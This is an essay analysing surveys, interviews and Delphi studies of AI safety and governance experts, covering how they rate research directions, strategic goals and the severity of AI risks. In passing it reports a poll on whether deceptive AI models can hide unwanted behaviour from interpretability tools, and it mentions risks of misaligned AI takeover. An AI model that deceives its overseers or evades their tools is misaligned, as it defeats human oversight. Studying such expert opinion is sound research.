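O'Brien and colleagues had specialists rate research within their own expertise. Other surveys ask alignment researchers to judge the whole field, including work they have never done, and to say whether it is succeeding. These respondents know about failed experiments and private doubts that outsiders would miss. But they joined the field because they believed in it, and people who think its whole approach is mistaken have probably left or never joined.

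### AE Studio's 2024 survey

Roughly 125 alignment researchers answered AE Studio's forum posts in spring 2024. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and about twenty other organisations, a list that includes any organisation with at least one respondent. Most were under 30, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years. Another 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

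On the whole, respondents disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived. They also disagreed that existing research covered the plausible approaches well. They then rated how promising they found the main types of research, which the survey took from a published review of active projects. From most to least promising, they were:

1. understanding existing models, through evaluations and interpretability
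2. controlling models, for example by removing deception or editing what a model has learned
3. getting AI systems to help solve the problem
4. theory, such as designs for provably safe systems

AE Studio concludes that the field should pursue more of the neglected approaches it promotes. It says its own approaches would probably fall under theory, the least popular category. It cautions against abandoning theory because of the ratings, and suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious.

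That may be true, but the survey didn't test it. Pessimism about the field also doesn't show that it needs different approaches. A pessimist might think interpretability would succeed with ten times as many people, or that the field has the right projects but too little time. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so many probably worried about running out of time. Respondents were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be, though they could still doubt that the field will solve the whole problem.

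AE Studio asked respondents an optional question about what the field neglects and why. It had strong opinions on the subject, so it had a language model summarise the answers and published the anonymised originals. Several respondents wanted more work with other disciplines, including cognitive psychology, neuroscience and game theory, but few suggested how to organise it.

### Predicting what colleagues think

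Respondents also predicted how the alignment community would rate each type of research, and their predictions closely matched the actual ratings. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), AE Studio's separate report on the alignment sample, calls the researchers' models of their field "well-calibrated".

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average prediction will always equal the average rating if respondents assume that everyone else shares their views. Suppose five researchers rate theory 5 out of 5, five rate it 1, and each predicts that the average will be the same as their own rating. The average rating and the average prediction are both 3, but every individual prediction is off by two points.

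Respondents didn't project their own views onto their colleagues on every question. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did, and they wrongly predicted that the community would see alignment research and work on more capable AI as incompatible. The raw data are public, so an analyst could check how much respondents projected on the research ratings by comparing each person's own rating with their prediction. Even if every prediction were accurate, this would show only that researchers know which work is popular, which helps when applying for a grant but isn't evidence that the popular work is better.

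### Who answered the 2024 survey

One forum commenter abandoned the questionnaire, which included a set of personality tests, because it was long and required answers to questions that didn't interest them. The commenter expected respondents to be junior people who placed a low value on their time, and suspected that many researchers would not answer candidly for a little-known, for-profit newcomer.

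AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. This answers the criticism that the sample consisted of hobbyists, but it could still have been junior, since a funded researcher may be only in their second year. AE Studio added that the survey took around 15 minutes, so the $40 donation was equivalent to $160 an hour. It also found that stricter eligibility rules left the main results unchanged, but filtering the responses can't recover the opinions of people who gave up partway through the survey.

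Other evidence supports the ranking. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, reported that its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 also preferred understanding existing models to controlling them, and put theory last. In the 2025 ranking of 105 research areas, evaluations did best and theories of deep learning worst. The three groups probably overlap, so their results are not independent.

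The field's preferences may also change as different people join it. The 2024 sample was 84% male, and among 719 later applicants to MATS, those interested in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks, were more heavily male than those interested in any other research direction. A field with more women might have rated interpretability somewhat lower.

### Seventeen interviews

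For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) conducted 17 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a fixed list of questions but can follow up on the answers. He asked what kind of research would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. The interviews collected people's reasons, which a rating of "very promising" doesn't show.

Six people named mechanistic interpretability, though two others were against it. Four chose black-box evaluations, which test a model through its behaviour alone, and four wanted research that would help governments regulate AI.

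People who backed the same research did so for different reasons. Neel Nanda called mechanistic interpretability "big if true", meaning that it might not work but would be very valuable if it did. Evan Hubinger thought it essential because he considered it the only robust way to rule out deception by a model. Both would presumably have given it a high rating, but evidence that another method could detect deception would weaken Hubinger's case more than Nanda's.

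One disagreement in the interviews depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra thought that black-box evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability might provide all of it but would first need breakthroughs that there might not be time for. Funders who expect dangerous AI within a few years have more reason to agree with her than those who expect it in twenty.

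Theory's low rating in the 2024 survey could likewise reflect two different opinions. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told McLean that theory-only projects had not worked well and that the current ones would not either. Hubinger agreed that the best work was now empirical, but defended the older theoretical work because researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Someone who shares his view could have rated theory highly in 2018 and poorly in 2024 without changing their mind about its merits.

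The numbers in this study are minimums because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone. "Six people favoured interpretability" therefore means that at least six of the 17 interviewees did. He chose interviewees partly for seniority and diversity of opinion, and partly because he could reach them. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long championed theoretical work and which several interviewees criticised. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, and he changed his questions during that time.

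Survey designers could use interviews like these to write better answer options. After asking whether interpretability is promising, they could ask whether respondents see it as essential, a long shot or a source of small, reliable gains.

### The 2026 polls on alignment controversies

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, began polling readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) explains that the group needed to know where people disagreed to plan its work. For the next round, CaML first polled a panel of researchers privately on 14 statements, then polled the forum on the same statements and one more. One copy of the announcement mentions 15 panellists, but the published comparison, CaML's *What is the Alignment Community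 Thinking?*, names 14.

The forum cast 1,444 votes on the 15 statements, an average of 96 each. Answers ran from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Forum | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| At the margin, work on s-risks matters more than work on existential risks | −1.2 on average | +1.2 on average |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools | 84% agreed | +0.4 on average |
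| Work on s-risks is making good progress and is on track | −2.0 on average; 3 of 73 agreed | Disagreed on the whole |
| Compassion should be among the characteristics that alignment promotes | +2.4 on average; 89% agreed | Not asked |

The panel and the forum differed most on the first statement, but the choice of panellists could explain the whole gap. Howie Lempel, a forum reader, counted about five panellists who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two more who focused on suffering. If those seven had averaged +3.6 and the other seven had matched the forum's −1.2, the panel's average would have been exactly +1.2. CaML accepted the criticism and updated the forum version to say that most panellists focused on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. It defended the choice by saying that people who had thought deeply about the subject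 helped to anchor the poll.

The panel's answers to the first statement also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Even if the 14 panelists were a random sample of researchers, the 95% confidence interval for researchers' average answer would run from about −0.6 to 3.0, which includes no preference.

The result on interpretability tools is more useful because the panel's focus on suffering affects it less. Forum readers were fairly sure that deceptive models would evade the tools, while panellists said it would depend on the details. One panellist expected serious trouble only if developers trained models under strong pressure or let them help train their successors. Both answers are consistent with interpretability's popularity in 2024, since a tool that a deceptive model can evade may still help find ordinary faults.

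Some of the gaps may come from differences in wording, because CaML added clarifications for the forum after the panel had commented on the statements. One forum reader objected that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on what terms such as "post-AGI" meant. CaML replied that more precise questions could be less accessible. Another reader reported changing an answer after reading a comment. A middle answer could mean either that the voter was well informed but undecided or that they had no idea.

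### Research that its practitioners avoid

*Studying People to Study AI* (August 2026) looked for neglected research by comparing what researchers do with what they say they value. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics about studies with human participants, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. They also interviewed 17 of the 93. They recruited mainly through a conference that both communities attend. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied how AI and society affect each other, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on ethical or philosophical questions.

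In every discipline, respondents valued research with human participants more than they practised it. The gap alone doesn't show that the method is neglected, because busy people could say the same of almost anything worthwhile, and saying so committed them to nothing. The researchers would have needed the same pair of ratings for a common technical method, such as building benchmarks, to tell whether the gap was unusual. People who like research with human participants may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

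In a separate question, respondents rated methods with and without human participants for tackling four risks, including loss of skills and human extinction. Technical researchers had a weaker preference for methods with human participants than researchers who studied society. The preference was also weaker for distant or less serious risks.

Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, averaging 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Harm to one's career averaged only 0.9. Yet one interviewee, a theorist, avoided studies with people because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research", and others had advisers who discouraged such work. A low average can understate an obstacle that stops a few people completely, especially if most of them have moved to another field.

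### What "neglected" means

Forum voters in the 2026 polls were most divided over the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML suggests that they had different comparisons in mind. One panellist agreed because very few safety researchers work on the problem, although animals probably experience most of the world's suffering. Another disagreed because the safety community pays the problem far more attention than the general public does. Anyone who thought the field neglected only animals, or only digital minds, was also instructed to agree, which probably raised the score.

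"Neglected" can mean that a subject has few people, little money or low esteem. These often go together, but they call for different remedies. A grant won't attract researchers who fear that the subject will hurt their reputation, while those who can't afford to run a study need money rather than praise. Whether a subject has too few people also depends on how many it deserves, so someone who thinks theory is hopeless will consider its handful of researchers enough, or too many.

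Researchers can at least count the people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations with their estimated full-time equivalents, a measure in which two half-time employees count as one. Adding up the technical organisations active in 2025 gives these totals:

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
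| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Theory, including provably safe AI | 13 | 2% |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 11 | 2% |
| Safety of brain-like AGI | 1 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 85 | 14% |

A year after researchers were surveyed in 2024, 222 people worked on the two types of research they had rated most promising, and 13 worked on theory, which they had rated least promising. This could mean that people move to the most promising work, or that they rate their own work as the most promising. Neither the count nor the survey is enough to tell which.

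The figures are rough. The count's author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what they call an intuitive guess. The count puts each organisation in one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers appear under interpretability. One commenter inferred from earlier upward revisions that the true total might be 50–100% higher. The non-technical list credits a Cambridge centre with 25 people, but one of its employees said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Errors this large would not erase the gap between interpretability and theory, but they make the figures too imprecise to rank theory against AI control.

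A survey of insiders can miss approaches that few or no people work on. The count's growth rate implies about 500 technical researchers in 2024, so AE Studio reached at most about a quarter of them. If each researcher had a one-in-four chance of answering, the survey had a 75% chance of missing the only person working on an approach and a 42% chance of missing all three members of a small team (0.75³). Respondents could not rate an approach that nobody works on, because the list came from a review of active projects, but they could suggest one in the free-text box.

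Counting papers or grants can also mislead. Two of McLean's interviewees complained that safety researchers publish much of their work only on forums, which a count of conference papers would miss. Costs also differ between kinds of research. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees put computational work at under $1,000 a paper, while another had planned a neuroscience study that would have cost $300,000. If a funder gave each kind of research $300,000, it would get one study of people and at least 300 computational papers, and a count of papers would make research on people look neglected.

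A survey could combine headcounts with opinions by showing respondents how many people currently work on each approach and asking where they would place the next 100 researchers. Someone who finds interpretability promising but thinks 122 people working on it is enough could then say so. The survey would need blank rows for approaches not on the list and some respondents from outside the field to fill them in.

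## Asking governance professionals about goals and strategy

A poll on political strategy needs a scale that includes negative ratings, because backing the wrong strategy can leave the world worse off than doing nothing. A funder might, for example, help pass a weak law that blocks a better one, or tie AI safety so closely to one party that the other rejects it. In alignment research, by contrast, backing an unproductive line of work mostly wastes the funder's money.

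The value of a strategic goal also depends on what else happens. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023), Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities gave the example of the October 2022 US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. He thought the restrictions probably helped a plan in which the US and its allies use their lead to prevent unsafe AI development, because those countries would keep more of the world's AI research capacity. He thought they probably hurt a plan that relies on an international agreement, because they raised tension with China, though they might also give the US more leverage in talks.

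Suppose two specialists agree that the controls are worth +2 if the US-led plan turns out to be the one that matters and −2 if the international plan does. The first specialist gives the US-led plan a 70% chance and rates the controls at 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.8. The second gives it a 30% chance and rates them at −0.8. They agree about the controls' value under each plan but give opposite ratings, and the average of zero looks like indifference.

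Respondents' priorities also depend on what they expect others to do. One respondent to a 2026 survey wanted existential risk funders to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. If those agencies cut their programmes, the same person should give the opposite answer, even if their view of the danger hasn't changed.

### The Rethink Priorities survey

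Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey, which 107 people (47% of those contacted) answered in October and November 2022. The person who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus, even on whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk.

Rethink Priorities asked respondents to rate 53 intermediate goals, suggest others and describe their theory of victory, or high-level plan for managing the arrival of very powerful AI. Respondents also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe and the date of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Aird believed respondents spent several hours each on the questionnaire, whereas the median time for the 2023 survey on safety practices was 11 minutes.

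For the funding question, respondents rated how excited or worried they would be, from −3 to 3, if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. Aird thought they probably assumed this funder would act sensibly, so a positive score doesn't mean they would welcome anyone else's attempt at the same goal. Respondents also rated the robustness of each answer, meaning how unlikely further research or debate was to change it.

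People first had to request access to the summary of results. By July 2023 Rethink Priorities had opened it to anyone with the link, but still expected readers to follow its policy on sharing the contents. Public discussion therefore relies largely on Aird's interview, in which he said which goals did well or badly but didn't give their scores. Without the scores, readers of the interview can't tell how close the top goals were or whether a goal's average hides disagreement among respondents.

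### What respondents favoured

Aird named these goals among the ones that respondents liked most:

- making very large computing clusters around the world more secure and easier to monitor
- convincing more people at leading companies in democracies that AGI poses massive risks
- increasing US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips
- improving coordination among leading developers
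- reducing the odds of conflict between great powers

A popular goal may still be a poor use of extra effort. For example, Aird considered the last goal good in almost any future, but thought more work on it would probably achieve little because many people already want to prevent such conflicts and doing so is hard.

Respondents disliked the idea of increasing government spending on AI research and development in general, as the researchers had expected. The researchers included a few goals that they considered bad but that some people were pursuing, since a poor rating might make those people reconsider. These items also showed that respondents were willing to reject proposals. But the researchers left out most goals they considered bad, along with most forecasting work and efforts to recruit and train people for the field, so readers can't infer a goal's popularity from its absence from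 the list.

Respondents suggested goals of their own, such as supporting third-party auditing organisations, slowing progress in AI capabilities and helping policymakers make better decisions. These suggestions were vaguer than the goals on the list.

Aird recalled that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If ratings for a goal that averaged +1, or "a little excited", followed a bell curve, about one respondent in eight would be on the worried side. If the goal could backfire, a funder should find out what those respondents know before funding it.

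The robustness ratings averaged near the middle of their scale. They help distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. If respondents are confident but divided, a debate might reveal the assumption on which they differ, but if most are unsure, the question needs more research.

The researchers did not ask people to rate each goal separately under each theory of victory. Aird listed five leading theories, drawing on the survey and on his wider knowledge of the field:

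- An international regime monitors AI development and enforces limits.
- The US and its allies use their influence to prevent unsafe development.
- The leading companies put safety first and coordinate among themselves.
- One company builds an aligned AGI just powerful enough to help end the period of greatest danger.
- Humanity muddles through with many overlapping safeguards.

Rating 53 goals under all five theories would take 265 answers, which is too many for a panel. Rating ten contested goals under three theories would take 30. It would also show whether people who disagree about export controls disagree about the controls themselves or about which plan is likely to matter.

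The answers are also dated, because respondents gave them before the release of ChatGPT. Aird later commented that the release helped open opportunities for policy that did not exist in 2022. Respondents' interest in public advocacy had surprised him at the time, but by the 2023 interview it no longer did.

### Whether to poll on strategy at all

One forum commenter argued that a survey is the wrong way to work out which goals to pursue. The commenter wanted researchers to start from the outcome they want, such as humanity surviving advanced AI, and work backwards to what would have to happen first. They would also look for the main barriers, gather information about the options and have critics attack the results. The main purpose would be to discover valuable goals and obstacles that nobody had thought of, which people cannot do by rating a fixed list.

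For example, suppose the goal is that no company secretly trains a dangerous model. Governments would then need to detect large training runs, which might require them to know where the chips are. That in turn might require chips that can report their location. Unlike a high average rating for chip security, this chain of reasoning shows why someone would spend money on it and what would make the spending pointless, such as a new method for training powerful models on ordinary hardware.

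But people who reason backwards from the same end can reach different goals. If a plan has four steps, each with an independent 80% chance of working, its overall chance is only 41% (0.8⁴), and two careful analysts may doubt different steps. Researchers can find such disagreements by polling people about the steps as well as the goal. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) took a related approach, using a two-round survey of European policymakers, researchers and NGOs to examine the tensions that experts see in AI governance.

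The commenter accepted that surveys help create common knowledge. Someone planning a campaign can learn that many colleagues consider it dangerous, and talk to them before doing something hard to undo. The list of goals was also useful. A reader exploring the field wrote that the list had made them appreciate how much there was to work on, and Aird knew of two training programmes that had put the report on their reading lists. This shows that the report was useful as a catalogue of options, but not that the highest-rated options were the best.

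Both methods rely on forecasts, and *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that experts and forecasters have failed to predict AI developments reliably. It recommends scenario planning, in which researchers test a strategy against several possible futures. A goal that does fairly well in all of them may be better than one that does very well in the most likely future and very badly in the others. Researchers could reason backwards to draw up the goals, then ask a panel to rate them in each scenario. The poll would be most useful for finding goals that some informed people think would do harm.

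### Where summit attendees would put resources

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees which risks and fields needed more or fewer resources "on the current margin". Answers ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The 59 people whose answers are public were all attending an event about existential risk, so they are not a representative sample of AI governance professionals.

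The strongest support was for work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for instance by creating a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future go well, not just avoid catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, averaged −0.14.

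That last result surprised the organisers, but it is close to neutral. The average would have been zero if eight of the 59 respondents had each answered one step higher. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. This is consistent with strategy depending on timelines, but someone who thinks AI is developing manageably might both expect AGI later and worry less about losing control of it.

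Attendees may have interpreted "on the current margin" differently. A forum commenter guessed that some imagined a growing budget and voted for more of almost everything, while others imagined a fixed budget, where more for one area meant less for another. Someone in the second group could think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still shift some funding away from it to a more neglected problem.

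The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and respondents could choose up to three of 14. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 who answered. Respondents may still have valued it highly but seen less need for more resources, since by one rough count it already employed the equivalent of about 600 full-time people in 2025. One respondent would have given "much more" to slowing or pausing AI, but the list of risks and fields had no separate category for it.

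The respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Because the question combined two outcomes, people who gave the same estimate may have had different outcomes in mind. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

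The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, earlier than most machine learning researchers in a 2023 survey expected full automation. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had covered only computer-based work.

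People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Timelines statistically accounted for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

Respondents to the Rethink Priorities survey had given advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by roughly 2042. The panels and definitions differed, so the nine-year difference doesn't measure how far opinion moved, but it does affect which goals make sense. Aird thought companies could change their practices fairly quickly in an emergency, whereas a treaty needs years of preparation. Someone who expects AGI in 2033 therefore has to decide soon whether a treaty is worth attempting.

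The organisers also reported broad agreement that the field is short of talent rather than money. They based this on memos attendees had written, not on survey answers, so there is no count of how many people agreed.

### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation, surveyed a different group between 30 April and 16 June 2026. It received 362 responses from people it emailed through its membership and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 9% worked mainly on governance or international law. While 73% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, only 39% did with technical developments in AI.

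Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (2026), report that more than 80% of respondents expected international AI governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent in 2035. Respondents answered with a slider on which 100 meant fully coherent, and the median answer was 29. Full coherence meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules, so someone who expected widespread but voluntary standards could reasonably have chosen a score below 50.

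Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep pace with AI. Roughly a third of respondents had stopped before this part of the questionnaire, so the 5% is about 12 people. The other 95% includes those who chose "neither lagging nor keeping pace", one of the five possible answers.

These are forecasts, and CFR did not ask what governments should do. One person who expects fragmentation might urge diplomats to work harder on a treaty, while another might tell them to give up and strengthen national laws.

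A specialist could consider a treaty very unlikely and still recommend working on it, because a recommendation depends on how much difference the work would make. Suppose a diplomatic programme would raise the chance of a treaty from 5% to 8%, and the treaty would be worth 100 points. The programme's expected value is 3 points. If spending the same money on a voluntary standard worth 20 points would raise its chance from 60% to 65%, the expected value of that spending is only 1 point.

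CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked respondents to suppose that each of seven events happened within three years and to rate how far it would shift their estimates. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026), Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% called such an accident the most likely trigger for change. The question doesn't support that claim, because respondents did not say how likely an accident was or choose the most likely trigger from the list.

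In the full results, a binding international treaty was also above 70%, which is unsurprising because coherent governance mostly means adopting common rules. Respondents separately chose what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035, and the most common answer was a bilateral agreement between the US and China. That answer was also conditional, so it doesn't show that they expected such an agreement or thought governments should prioritize it.

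## Repeating the survey until views settle: the Delphi method

Someone who rates export controls at −2 might change her mind after reading why a colleague gave them +2, but a one-time survey records only her first opinion. A Delphi study would let her revise it.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts answered a series of questionnaires about how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US arms production by a given amount. Their estimates converged, but nobody could check whether they had become more accurate.

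Before the rounds of anonymous rating, feedback and revision begin, researchers write the questions and definitions and test them on a few people. They also need a rule for when to stop. They can stop when the panel agrees, when answers no longer change, or after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose ten experts rate a measure 2 out of 5, ten rate it 5, and no one changes their rating between the second and third rounds. A researcher who stops when answers are stable will report that the panel is split, while one who waits for agreement will keep sending questionnaires until people give in or drop out. Saeri and colleagues, who ran the largest Delphi study of AI risk covered here, held three rounds.

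### What a second look corrects and what it distorts

Anonymity keeps famous experts from swaying the rest, but it doesn't remove the pressure to conform, since a chart of the ratings still shows each expert what the majority thinks.

Reading other people's reasons can also reveal misunderstandings. One of Saeri and colleagues' panellists raised their rating of how vulnerable education is to interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly" after considering others' comments. Another objected to the panel's rating of AI users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, arguing that such attacks may harm users but that developers and deployers are exposed to them. The study's definition of vulnerability covered both exposure and sensitivity to harm, so panellists could read it either way.

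More rounds can't fix a flawed question. The 24 risks included mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient, but the severity scale listed only harms to people, property, institutions and the environment. Experts interpreted the question in different ways, and the researchers left those answers out of their main charts.

Ratings can also move because of social pressure. An expert who sees that most of the panel chose 5 may change a 3 to a 4 just to avoid standing out, which raises agreement although nobody has learned anything. The study of New Zealand bays mentioned at the start found that consulting experts as a group made them more consistent but also more uncertain, so converging answers don't necessarily reflect growing confidence. Some of the 2026 panellists resisted the majority. One, who thought false information made every kind of actor highly vulnerable, wrote, "It may not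 be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The researchers published too few comments on each risk to show how common such resistance was.

Agreement can also rise because dissenters leave. Suppose 20 experts rate how responsible regulators are for a risk, and 12 give a rating of 5, five give a 4 and three give a 2. Of these ratings, 85% are within one point of the median of 5, so the panel misses a 90% threshold. If two of the three dissenters skip the next round, 17 of the remaining 18 ratings (94%) are within one point and the panel passes, although nobody has changed their mind.

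In the 2026 study, 58 of the 272 experts (21%) did not complete all three rounds. The results section doesn't report whether those 58 answered differently from the rest, or how far ratings moved between rounds. The researchers have published their data, so an analyst could check both. Without that analysis, it is unclear whether the agreement in the final round came from discussion, came from dropout, or existed from the start.

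Later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in, which probably affected how much people changed their ratings. This saved a lot of work, because panellists claimed expertise in about eight risks on average, and rating eight risks in full meant entering roughly 300 numbers. But an expert who left a rating unchanged could have reconsidered it carefully or just clicked past it.

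The feedback also gave extra influence to people who wrote comments. Experts saw the comments and an AI-generated summary of them, along with charts of the ratings. The supplement's example, on AI that pursues its own goals, shows 12 comments on experts' reasoning about severity, although more than 120 panellists had claimed expertise in that risk.

### How the 2026 panel rated severity

The panel came from 37 countries, though mostly from Europe and North America. The researchers took the 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Experts rated how severe each risk they knew about would be over the next five years, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to it, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing it.

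The experts rated severity under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For each scenario, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm.

The severity score is the average outcome, weighted by those points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm (scored as 1), 30% of minor harm (2), 30% of substantial harm (3), 15% of severe harm (4) and 5% of catastrophe (5). Multiplying each chance by its score gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to 2.55.

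The score can hide the extremes. An expert who is certain that the harm will be substantial produces a 3, and so does one who sees an even chance of negligible harm and catastrophe. It therefore helps to read the chance of catastrophe separately. These were the five risks with the highest severity scores:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Severity score, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
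|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The severity scores are nearly equal, but the chances of catastrophe differ more.

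Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or higher with mitigations.

Both counts depend on where the 10% line falls. The five remaining risks were all within about two percentage points of it, and only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm. For false information, one of the 18, the interval extends below 10%. Saeri and colleagues call the line a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. Yet on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that under most risk-governance frameworks a 10% chance of catastrophe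 over five years would be "intolerable" and require action. That argument holds only if the percentages are roughly right as forecasts, but according to the paper they summarise what experts believe rather than how often such events would happen.

The percentages are also averages, and the paper reports that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. If nine experts in ten put it at 1% and the tenth puts it at 91%, the average is 10%, an estimate none of them gave.

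Readers also can't add the risks together, because they overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). According to the paper, the panel did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. According to a University of Queensland press release (2026), experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over five years. Taken at face value, the ratings support that figure as a minimum, since the figure for dangerous capabilities alone was over 20%, but it isn't the panel's estimate for AI as a whole.

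### What counted as a catastrophe

A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold for deaths. If the two marked equal harms, each death would be valued at $100,000, about a hundredth of what US agencies typically assume when they assess safety rules.

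One panellist showed how easily job losses could count as a catastrophe on this scale. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year each lost their jobs for a year, the lost pay would come to $100 billion. These losses would count even if AI made society richer overall, because the scale doesn't subtract benefits.

Others compared yearly losses with a threshold of $20 billion, or $100 billion spread over five years. One of them believed that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that, which would make a catastrophe almost certain on this reading. Someone who pictured a single disaster could accept the same figure for scams and still consider a catastrophe unlikely. The published scale doesn't specify which reading is correct.

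The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after six experts tested the questionnaire, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. "Severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, which left a gap, and one panellist asked what to choose for a loss between the two figures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that another level would have made the survey more demanding. They also accept that the harms within each level may not be equivalent, and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

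A simpler improvement would be to ask about deaths and financial losses separately. Legislators could then see whether a 12% chance of catastrophe mostly reflects fear of mass death or of expensive fraud.

### What counted as a pragmatic mitigation

The scenario with mitigations doesn't specify any particular law, safeguard or budget. One panellist explained their ratings for dangerous capabilities by listing mandatory testing before release and controls on computing power. Another thought AI's concentration of wealth would need regulation on an unprecedented scale, which they did not consider pragmatic. A third objected to the words "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear plants don't economise on safety.

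So a small drop between the scenarios might mean that experts thought strong measures would fail, or that they imagined weak ones. The researchers kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people's answers without meaning much to them. People who tested the survey had also understood the phrase as realistic near-term action. But the researchers concede that experts may have pictured different policies, which makes the comparison less precise.

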